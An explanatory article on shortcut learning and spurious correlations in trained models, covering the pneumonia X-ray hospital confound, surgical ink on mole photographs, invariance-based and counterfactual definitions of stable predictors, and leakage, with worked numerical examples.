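# The gap between the predictors people expect to be stable and the features a trained model uses

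## What a feature is and when a model uses it

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a program sets by working through examples with known answers. The people who want the model usually already have views, called domain expectations, about which properties of the input should determine the answer. A radiologist, for instance, expects pneumonia to show in the lungs. The program has no access to these expectations. It keeps whatever settings give good answers on the examples, and those settings may depend on properties that nobody had in mind and that stop predicting the answer at the next hospital or in the next year. Researchers in computer vision, medicine and language processing have studied the resulting gap under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and spurious correlation.

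### The pneumonia classifier

In an often-retold medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image-recognition network, of a kind now outdated, on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figure is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval (0.885) is below 0.931.

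At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so the hospital alone is a strong predictor of the label. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule can't distinguish between patients, the network's score dropped to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

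Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. Heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to the network's answers highlighted a small metal token, which radiology technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side.

Later accounts tend to merge the two networks. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, both describe the pneumonia classifier itself as using the token. The original evidence is weaker. Zech and colleagues wrote that models "can leverage" such marks where they correlate with disease. They also found that the token wasn't needed to identify the hospital, since in a typical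 NIH image about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to do so with 95% certainty.

In a further experiment on the pneumonia network, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on its own hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on its own hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital informative was enough to improve the network's score on its own hospitals and worsen it in Indiana, which is good evidence that the network used the hospital. The idea that it used the token in particular is still a plausible guess.

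### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler, hypothetical example. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on these photographs but fails on an easy one of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

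The cow-and-camel example is a thought experiment, though people often cite it as a finding. The real photographs behind it come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) and contain no camels. A commercial image labeller gave "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow on an Alpine pasture, but for one by the sea its top answers were "water" and "beach", and "cow" was not among them. Three pictures prove little, but Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Its error was 19% at camera sites it had seen and 41% at new sites in the same region. When every picture was cropped to the animal, the error was 8% at the familiar sites and 20% at the new ones. It still more than doubled, so the scenery around the animal can't explain the whole increase.

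### How fitting and testing work

Supervised learning, the kind of fitting at issue, starts from pairs: an input *x*, such as a photograph, and a label *y*, the right answer as somebody recorded it. The model *f*, with adjustable numbers θ, turns each input into a prediction, usually a set of probabilities. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake. Under the common cross-entropy loss, giving probability *p* to the right label costs −ln *p*, which is 0.11 at *p* = 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. The training loss is the average price over all *n* examples,

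L(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>),

and fitting means nudging θ, over and over, in whatever direction lowers L. As Ye and colleagues point out, this procedure takes no account of which attribute of the input a prediction rests on. A correct "cow" costs the same whether the network got there by the horns or by the grass.

Developers hold some examples back to test how well a trained model does on examples it wasn't trained on. Zech and colleagues used 70% of their patients for fitting, 10% for choices such as when to stop training, and 20% for the final test. Holding patients back guards against overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. But the held-back patients came from the same hospitals in the same proportions, so this was a same-distribution test, meaning that the training and test data sampled the same underlying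 mix of cases.

Developers often deliberately keep the mix the same in training and test data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling discards the record of what changes from one writer to the next, which would be useful to know before using the model on a new writer's digits.

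A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Indiana and the beach are both examples. Zech and colleagues noted that their networks had not overfitted in the usual sense, since the 0.931 was a score on held-back patients. A model can score well on a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data and still fail when the distribution shifts.

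### Three meanings of "feature"

In a hospital spreadsheet, a feature is a column, such as age, temperature or whether the patient smokes. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a work on explaining classifiers, uses the word this way, numbering the features from 1 to *m* and giving each its own range of values. This definition doesn't suit photographs. The pneumonia network took in a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and no single pixel can show that a lung is cloudy.

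For images and text, "feature" more often means a function of the input, which is any rule that takes in the whole input and returns a number, such as how furry the animal looks or how much of the picture is green. The rule doesn't need to have a name in English. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) applies the word to patterns that predict the label very well but that humans can't understand.

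Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" in another sense. For each input, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in that space, in practice often a direction, that is associated with a concept and causally relevant to it. Definitions of a feature as a column or a function do not include this causal requirement.

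From here on, "feature" means a function of the input unless stated otherwise. This is the broadest of these meanings. A column is the function that returns one entry of the input. A direction *v* also defines a function, because projecting the activations *h*(*x*) onto it gives a number, *v*·*h*(*x*), for every input. The definition includes both the properties a radiologist cares about and those a network computes.

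### Present in the network, or used by it

A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the output. A model can contain information about a feature without relying on it.

Suppose a toy network reduces each X-ray to two internal numbers: *a*, how cloudy the lungs look, from 0 to 1, and *b*, which is 1 for Mount Sinai and 0 for NIH. Its pneumonia score is 4*a* + 0*b*, so a Mount Sinai patient with *a* = 0.7 scores 2.8. The value of *b* identifies the hospital without error, but changing it to 0 leaves the score at 2.8. Changing *a* to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.8. If a second network has the same two internal numbers but computes the score as 4*a* + 2*b*, the hospital is just as easy to identify from *b*, but changing *b* to 0 now lowers the same patient's score from 4.8 to 2.8.

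Inspecting *a* and *b* cannot tell these networks apart. Comparing their scores on ordinary patients may not either, because if lungs at Mount Sinai really are cloudier, both networks give higher scores there. To distinguish them, one has to change the hospital while keeping the lungs the same. In the toy example, one could also read the zero off the formula, which is the same intervention done on paper, but this is impractical for the pneumonia network, which had about seven million adjustable numbers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models can behave identically through radically different mechanisms.

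Researchers usually check what information a network contains with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the network's activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested what a successful probe proves. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 83% of the time in one such network, about the same as in a matching network trained on pairs with mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from ready-made word representations. When the researchers started from random ones instead, with ordinary training pairs, the probe's accuracy for that type of network fell to 61%.

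A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision network that counts objects. In its early layers, the image patches showing objects affect the answer, but probes recover little of the count from them. In its last layers, a probe can easily read the count from patches that no longer seem to affect the answer.

The results are less clear-cut in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, and split the model's activations into thousands of components. They then deleted 16 components at a time and counted how many True/False answers flipped. Deleting components that weigh heavily in the probe and also score high on a measure of the model's sensitivity flipped 13% of answers. Deleting components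 that weigh heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The 13% is not very surprising, because Tiwari and colleagues chose those components partly for their sensitivity scores, and the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose components on one half of the data and tested on the other. Still, most of what the probe uses has little effect on the model's answers. Better data for the probe won't necessarily help. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes on a toy network failed the intervention test even with exhaustive data.

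Researchers can also intervene on the input, which is often easier and closer to what a user cares about. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran the test that is missing from the metal token story. Their heatmaps also highlighted left/right markers, so they swapped the markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which shows that the model relied on the markers. A null result would have been harder to interpret, particularly for an intervention inside the network. Barez and colleagues warn that a structure researchers have found there may be only one of several that carry the same concept.

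### Expectation against reliance

Any feature now fits into one of four boxes, based on whether the model uses it (the column) and whether people expect it to be stable (the row). Interventions show whether the model uses it, but people may disagree about whether to expect it to be stable.

| | The model relies on it | The model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect it to matter** | Agreement: the animal's shape decides "cow" | Neglect: the shape is in plain view and has no effect |
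| **People expect it not to matter** | Unexpected reliance: the grass decides "cow" | Agreement: the grass has no effect, even if a probe can read it |

The boxes sort features, so a single model can have features in all of them. The pneumonia network still ranked patients better than chance within each hospital, which the hospital's identity cannot explain. The network very likely used both something in the lungs and the hospital's identity.

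Unexpected reliance has received most of the attention, and many researchers would call the correlation behind it spurious, though that word has several meanings. A model that relies on such a correlation can fail when the distribution shifts, for example when the grass is missing from the image. The reliance can also cause harm without a shift. Zech and colleagues describe X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at any hospital that treats its patients, but miss an untreated patient in the emergency department. Testing at other hospitals will not always expose reliance on shortcuts. The COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues lost half of their performance at new hospitals, but some of the remaining performance also depended on shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned,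 that worked at both the original and new hospitals.

Neglect is harder to notice, because even when the feature people count on contributes nothing, nobody has reason to check as long as some other feature gives the right answers. In current medical systems that take an image and a question, the neglected feature can be the entire image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat every leading model and the radiologists on that benchmark.

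Removing the image shows that the benchmark hardly requires it, but not whether a model uses the image when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's X-ray. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes regardless of the image. Three others did respond to the image, but when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, they still repeated roughly half of the answers they had originally got right. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two of the five systems that had the images, and 91.8% on a set of questions where the right answer was always Yes. The systems' stated confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that radiologists had marked as showing the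 disease, so a doctor could not have used it to identify those answers.

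## What people mean by a stable or a spurious predictor

Hardly anyone thinks a classifier should recognise cows by the grass around them, but people give different reasons. Grass doesn't make an animal a cow, it may be missing from other photographs, and a person wouldn't use it to identify a cow. These reasons all lead to the same conclusion here but conflict in harder cases, so it matters which one a researcher has in mind when calling a predictor stable or spurious.

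### Moonlight, film genre and surgical ink

The phase of the moon affects both how bright the nights are and how far the sea rises and falls. As Bell and Wang point out, night-time brightness therefore correlates with the tidal range, although neither affects the other. Tides are largest at both full moon, when the nights are brightest, and new moon, when they are darkest, so the relation isn't linear. A flexible model could still learn it and predict tides fairly well.

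*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a program that reads a film review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. Replacing the name of Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with that of Hugh Grant, known for romances, changes the prediction. This change may be statistically justified. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, genre helps to predict the rating, but it is less clear whether the program should use it.

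Doctors sometimes outline a mole that interests them in surgical ink, and the outline ends up in the photograph. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found ink in 621 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public collection that researchers use to train skin-cancer classifiers. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without marks in violet dye. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It also caught all 23 melanomas instead of 22, because the ink raised its scores for both kinds of mole.

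Cropping the pictures to the mole reduced the false alarms to 3. That is fewer than without ink, so something else around the mole, or the mole's size in the frame, was probably affecting the network too. The researchers suspected that ink had been more common on the melanomas in the network's training images.

### Association without causation

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other. Bell and Wang describe two ways this can happen. The correlation may be an accident of the sample, like a link between the moon's phase and air quality that disappears when someone collects more data. Or a third variable may affect both, as the moon affects the tides and the brightness of the night. On a popular view of causation, the way to find out whether one variable causes another is to change the first and see whether the second changes. For example,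 lighting the shore with lamps wouldn't change the tides, so the brightness of the night doesn't cause them.

Moonlight is therefore a spurious predictor of tides in the statistical sense, however well it predicts them and however long the relation lasts. A forecaster can still use it to predict the tide, but it would not help someone who wanted to change the tide.

The correlation between ink and melanoma, however, isn't spurious under this definition, because the ink is an indirect effect of the disease. Melanoma changes how a mole looks, which worries the doctor, who then marks it with a pen. A stricter definition could accept only *causes* of the label. This would rule out the ink, but also the mole's irregular border and the cloudy lungs in an X-ray, which are effects of disease too. Doctors mostly diagnose disease from its effects, so a definition that excludes them is of little use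 to a doctor.

Whether film genre is a spurious predictor of ratings depends on facts that nobody has recorded. If a person's taste determines both which films they watch and how generously they rate them, genre is spurious. If the same viewer would have given the same story an extra star had it been a romance, part of the correlation between genre and rating is causal.

### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

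Researchers who train a model on a fixed set of photographs can't intervene on the world the photographs came from, which may be why so few of them use the causal definition. To find out what they use instead, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They retrieved 713 papers, drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 often-cited works from the bibliographies. Both read these 65 independently and noted how each justified its use of the word, then compared notes and settled on four recurring reasons, which they call pragmatic frames. With an assistant, they applied the frames to the other 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

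| Frame | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on new data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | have to do with the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

The shares overlap because a paper can give several reasons. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. That figure is probably too low for machine learning as a whole, since researchers who think in causal terms may write about "invariance" or "confounding" instead and be missed by the search. But it does describe the people who use the word "spurious", most of whom don't use it in the statistical sense.

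Bell and Wang find a problem with each frame. Relevance depends on how one describes the task. One of their examples is a picture labeled "tench" from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of image. It shows a person posing with a freshly caught fish. Only the fish counts as relevant because ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person", and a different list of labels would have made the person relevant too. Similarly, genre is irrelevant if the task is to judge what the review says about the film, but useful if the task is to guess the number of stars.

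Whether a correlation generalizes depends on which new data it is tested on. No correlation holds under every conceivable change, so under the broadest definition all correlations are spurious. Researchers rarely say how widely they want a correlation to hold, and a test in another city may give a different result from a test on another continent.

We can judge a predictor by its human-likeness only if we know how people do the task. Much of the evidence on human vision comes from participants in rich Western countries, and some findings differ substantially elsewhere. Many developers also want a system that does better than people. Human-likeness may not even rule out ink as a predictor, since a dermatologist who saw a colleague's mark around a mole would probably take it as a warning.

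People can object to a correlation because it is harmful, even when it is real and stable. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so the mention of such a group helps predict that a post is toxic. A filter that uses this will also block harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay. Researchers also sometimes object to a correlation because it involves a sensitive attribute, whether or not it hurts anyone. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women. Researchers treat gender as a spurious predictor of hair colour in this dataset, though Bell and Wang doubt that the correlation does much harm.

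A formal definition can still be ambiguous. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but they also call such attributes non-essential and say their correlations are liable to change when the data change. These are three separate ideas, and the first can't be literally true of the training data, because fitting a model to that data would not favor using an attribute that predicted nothing there.

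*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a more exact definition, which divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in use it carries none. This amounts to the generalizability frame with both the training data and the data in use specified. By this definition, ink is spurious for a clinic that marks every mole or none, but not for a clinic where doctors mark moles as they did in the training images.

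### The same relation in every environment

Developers usually can't see the data their model will be used on, but they may have data from several sources, such as hospitals, years or experimental conditions. Each source is called an environment, and developers can ask which relations hold in all of them.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this idea to look for causes. Write *X<sup>e</sup>* and *Y<sup>e</sup>* for the input and the label in environment *e*. A set of features *S* is invariant if the label has the same distribution, given those features, in any two environments *e* and *e′*:

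P(*Y<sup>e</sup>* | *X<sup>e</sup><sub>S</sub>* = *s*) = P(*Y<sup>e′</sup>* | *X<sup>e′</sup><sub>S</sub>* = *s*).

Peters and colleagues proved for linear models that the direct causes of the label, taken together, pass this test, as long as whatever differs between the environments does not act on the label itself. Indirect causes may fail, and so may an incomplete set of direct causes. In one of their examples, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in undisturbed cells. Once they took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, they could no longer detect a difference. This makes YPL273W a candidate cause but doesn't prove that it is one, because a difference could remain undetected.

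Arjovsky and colleagues ask for somewhat less. They let Φ be any function of the input that the model might compute, and require only that the label's *expected value* be the same:

E[*Y<sup>e</sup>* | Φ(*X<sup>e</sup>*) = *h*] = E[*Y<sup>e′</sup>* | Φ(*X<sup>e′</sup>*) = *h*]

for every value *h* that occurs in both environments. With the usual loss functions, this is the same as saying that one classifier on top of Φ is the best possible in every environment at once. For a yes/no label, coded as 1 and 0, the expected value is just the probability of a yes, and the two definitions coincide.

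In the cows and camels example, Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. If half the pictures in each country show camels, and 10% of the camels stand on grass, then a picture with grass shows a cow with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89 in the first country and 0.90 in the second. A picture without grass shows a cow with probability 0.18 in the first and 0.10 in the second. Grass therefore fails the test, though someone who had only the pictures with grass would need thousands of them to notice.

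Their numerical example shows what invariance can cost. A quantity *Y* has one cause, *X*<sub>1</sub>, and one effect, *X*<sub>2</sub>:

*X*<sub>1</sub> = noise with variance σ²
*Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> + noise with variance σ²
*X*<sub>2</sub> = *Y* + noise with variance 1

σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In both, the best prediction from the cause alone is *X*<sub>1</sub> itself. The best prediction from both features is 0.09*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.91*X*<sub>2</sub> in the first environment and 0.05*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.95*X*<sub>2</sub> in the second, so it isn't invariant. But it is far more accurate, with an average squared error of about 0.9 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant rule. The invariant rule is preferable only if one expects that something might disturb *X*<sub>2</sub>. For example, if a broken instrument records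 *X*<sub>2</sub> as a million, the accurate rule is off by more than 900,000, while the invariant rule is unaffected.

In the same example, the average of *Y* for a given *X*<sub>1</sub> is the same in both environments, but the spread around that average differs, so *X*<sub>1</sub> passes the test of Arjovsky and colleagues and fails the stricter test of Peters and colleagues.

Both tests depend on how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues point out that many different sets of features can pass if the environments are all alike. Ink passes if every clinic in the data marks moles in the same way, and genre passes if every website has the same kinds of fans. Moonlight passes month after month at one harbour, but not across harbours with tides of different sizes. A model that passes isn't always useful, either. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a model can be invariant even if it ignores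 its input altogether.

A more awkward problem is that good medical signs may not be invariant. Suppose that 90% of patients with pneumonia have cloudy lungs, as do 10% of patients without it. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones (34.2% against 1.2%), so a cloudy X-ray would mean an 82% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 10% chance at NIH. The chance changes because whatever makes pneumonia more common at one hospital acts on the label itself, which is the exception that Peters and colleagues had to make. When radiologists call cloudy lungs a stable sign, they presumably mean that X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same everywhere, whereas both tests concern the chance of pneumonia given the X-ray.

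### The same prediction if one thing had been different

Veitch and colleagues need only one environment. They start with a factor *Z* that an analyst thinks should not matter, such as the film's genre. *X*(*z*) stands for the input that we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had been the same. For a review of a horror film, *X*(horror) is the review as it stands, and *X*(romance) is what the same person would have written if the film had been a romance. Counterfactual invariance to *Z* means that switching *Z* from one value to another leaves the output of the predictor, *f*, unchanged:

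*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*))

whichever two values *z* and *z′* the analyst picks, leaving aside cases that have zero probability of occurring.

The photographs of moles with and without ink are about as close as anyone can get to observing both *X*(ink) and *X*(no ink). The network's scores changed, so it isn't invariant to ink. We can conclude this without knowing the habits of other clinics. It is harder to observe both versions of a review, because replacing Adam Sandler with Hugh Grant leaves the rest of the text about a comedy, which isn't what the reviewer would have written about a romance.

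Sometimes an analyst can prove that *Z* doesn't matter. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two optimisation programs would be better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both programs use only comparisons, such as whether one point is lower than another, so stretching the heights without changing their order can't affect which program wins. The model explained 85% of the variation in the results on ordinary functions, but only 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both.

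There is no such proof for genre. Veitch and colleagues say that whether genre is spurious depends on the application and is for each analyst to judge. Their definition covers what it means to respect that judgement, but not how to make it.

A counterfactual review, one that would have been written under different circumstances, cannot be observed. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what pattern an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. That pattern depends on which variables cause which.

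Suppose readers in an online shop vote on whether a product review is helpful, and let *Z* be whether the review is positive or negative. Readers vote after reading, so the review's text, *X*, is a cause of the label, which is the vote. *Z* and the votes may still have a common cause. For example, people who buy books may write kinder reviews and also vote more freely. In this case, an invariant predictor *f* must give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews, written *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

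With star ratings, the label is instead a cause of the text, because the reviewer has an opinion of the film and writes the text to explain it. An invariant predictor must then give the same distribution of predictions for each genre *among reviews with the same rating*, or *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*.

Some invented numbers show why the two signs differ. Suppose 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror film reviews are favourable, and a predictor that looks only for praise is right 90% of the time in both genres. For the helpful votes, suppose all the positive reviews are of books, all the negative ones are of clothes, and half of each are detailed. Book buyers vote 90% of detailed reviews helpful and 50% of the others. Clothes buyers vote less freely, marking 50% of detailed reviews helpful and 10% of the others. A predictor calls a review helpful if it is detailed.

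| Predictor | "Yes" predictions among all reviews | "Yes" predictions among reviews whose true label is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable rating, from praise alone | 74% for romance, 42% for horror | 90% for romance, 90% for horror |
| Helpful, from detail alone | 50% for positive, 50% for negative | 64% for positive, 83% for negative |

Neither predictor uses *Z*, and neither shows the sign that belongs to the other. The praise detector flags more romances because more of the romance reviews are favourable. The detail detector finds more detail among the negative reviews that won votes, because those reviews had stricter readers and needed the detail to do so. An analyst who applied the wrong sign would throw out a predictor that works correctly. Veitch and colleagues found that training a model to show the wrong sign can even make it more sensitive to changes in *Z*.

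So the analyst has to know how the labels came about, and can't learn this from the text alone. The same product review is a cause of its helpful votes and an effect of its author's star rating. Knowing the causal direction isn't always enough, either. If the link between *Z* and the votes comes from how the reviews were selected for the data set rather than from a common cause, the sign for helpful votes can switch to the one for star ratings.

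A predictor may also show the right sign without being invariant. The signs concern whole groups of reviews, and changing the genre could raise some predictions and lower others without changing the overall spread. Dependence on *Z* can also stay hidden if the data lacks some genres or the analyst has overlooked a common cause of the genre and the text.

Where *Z* is race or sex, the sign for helpful votes is demographic parity and the sign for star ratings is equalized odds, both well-known standards of fairness. These standards generally conflict. Veitch and colleagues suggest that the causal structure could be used to choose between them, but leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

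Counterfactual invariance also differs from stability. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore any detail the enthusiasm produced, even if that detail would improve its predictions in every market.

### Available, and not a copy of the answer

People who build prediction systems have a separate word, leakage, for a predictor that gives away the answer. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that should not be legitimately available. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage had affected 294 papers. One of the eight types they distinguish is the use of illegitimate features, and they give the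 example of a model that predicts high blood pressure partly from whether the patient takes drugs for it.

A model that predicts a disease from whether the patient takes a drug for it has two problems. A new patient isn't taking the drug yet, so the information will be missing when a doctor wants the prediction. If the patient is taking it, someone has already made the diagnosis and the model only repeats it. A legitimate predictor is therefore one that is available when the model is used and is not a result of what the model is predicting.

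The second condition needs care, because pneumonia causes cloudy lungs and nobody objects to using those as a predictor. The drug is different because it follows from a diagnosis that someone has already made. Rulers in photographs of moles raise the same problem. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler is associated with cancer for reasons unrelated to the lesion's appearance. The Statistics.com article *controlling leaks* describes a model that did well because most of the cancerous moles in its training images had rulers beside them. The article classes this as leakage, since the ruler in effect indicated the dermatologist's opinion.

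Ink also reflects a doctor's opinion, so a tool that relies on it repeats what doctors already think. But the final diagnosis in these cases usually comes from a laboratory, and a doctor's suspicion is evidence of what the laboratory will find. A hospital could reasonably use the ink to rank a backlog of photographs that its doctors had already marked, but ink is an illegitimate feature for an app that people use at home before seeing a doctor. Kapoor and Narayanan offer no general rule. They say that the judgement takes domain knowledge, and they ask researchers to state which features suit the task and why.

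How much the ink reveals about doctors' opinions also depends on which moles are in the collection. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas that have spread deeper into the skin from those that have not. Its developers kept the photographs with ink because they judged that it was probably less of a problem in their set, where every lesion needed surgery and none was benign. Doctors might still have chosen the more suspicious-looking lesions to outline.

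Genre is legitimate on both counts, because it is known before anyone writes a review and nobody works it out from the star rating. Moonlight is too, because astronomers can calculate the moon's phase years ahead. The hospital in the pneumonia example is also legitimate, since staff know which hospital they are in and don't learn it from the diagnosis, but it can still fail as a predictor at another hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan do count that case as leakage, but of another type, in which the test data don't represent the population that the researchers make claims about.

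### Where the definitions disagree

The entries below say whether each predictor is spurious under each definition.

| Reason for calling a predictor spurious | Ink, for melanoma | Genre, for star ratings | Moonlight, for tides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not causal | No: disease leads to ink, through the doctor | Yes, if viewers' tastes explain the link | Yes: the moon drives both |
| Not relevant to the task | Yes, if the task is to judge the mole | Depends on whether the task is to judge the text or guess the stars | No, if the task is only to forecast |
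| Does not generalize | Yes, where doctors mark moles differently | Yes, where the audience is different | No, at the same harbour |
| Not what a person would use | Unclear: a colleague's mark is a hint | No, for a person who knows the fans | No |
| Harmful | Yes: false alarms | Seldom | No |
| Relation varies between environments | Only if the data include clinics with different habits | Only if the data include different audiences | Only if the data include different harbours |
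| Prediction should not change with it | Yes, once an analyst decides so | Yes, once an analyst decides so | Yes, once an analyst decides so |
| Not legitimate at the time of use | Yes, if no doctor has seen the mole yet | No | No |

Only the row for counterfactual invariance gives the same answer in all three columns, and there the analyst supplies the answer. Ink meets the oldest definition, even though it is the predictor people most want to exclude. Moonlight fails that definition but is otherwise hard to fault. Most entries carry a condition because the answer depends on where people will use the model, what they want it for, or when they need the prediction, none of which is recorded in a table of inputs and labels.

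From here on, a *stable* predictor is one that has the same relation to the label across the conditions in which people will use the model. Calling a correlation *spurious* means only that someone judges that the model should not use it, and each use of the word needs a stated reason.

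## Why training picks features people did not expect

A cow classifier can rely on grass for several reasons. Grass may carry information about the label that the animal's shape does not, so the most accurate predictor has to use it. Grass and shape may predict the label equally well, so using either gives the same score. Or grass may be easier for the training procedure to learn, even when shape is the better cue. In the first case, a model that does not use grass will score lower on data like its training data, but in the other two it will not necessarily do so.

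### When the best predictor needs the background

Suppose half of the training photographs show cows and half show camels. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label in 95% of them. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 85%, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Suppose also that errors in the two cues are independent given the label.

The best possible predictor adds up the evidence from the two cues. A cue that is right with probability *p* contributes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), its log-odds, in favour of the label it indicates:

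background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
shape: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

If both cues indicate a cow, the total is 4.68, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. If they disagree, the background outweighs the shape by 1.21, and the predictor gives the background's label a probability of 77%. The best predictor therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree, and the shape affects only its confidence. The same predictor might then be used in a region where backgrounds match the label only 10% of the time, but the animals look the same as before.

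| Predictor | Accuracy in training | Average loss in training | Accuracy in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, combined as well as possible | 95% | 0.14 | 10% |
| Background alone | 95% | 0.20 | 10% |
| Shape alone | 85% | 0.42 | 85% |

More photographs from the same source would not help, because the background would still predict the correct label 95% of the time. In a structural conflict like this one, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use a feature that people reject.

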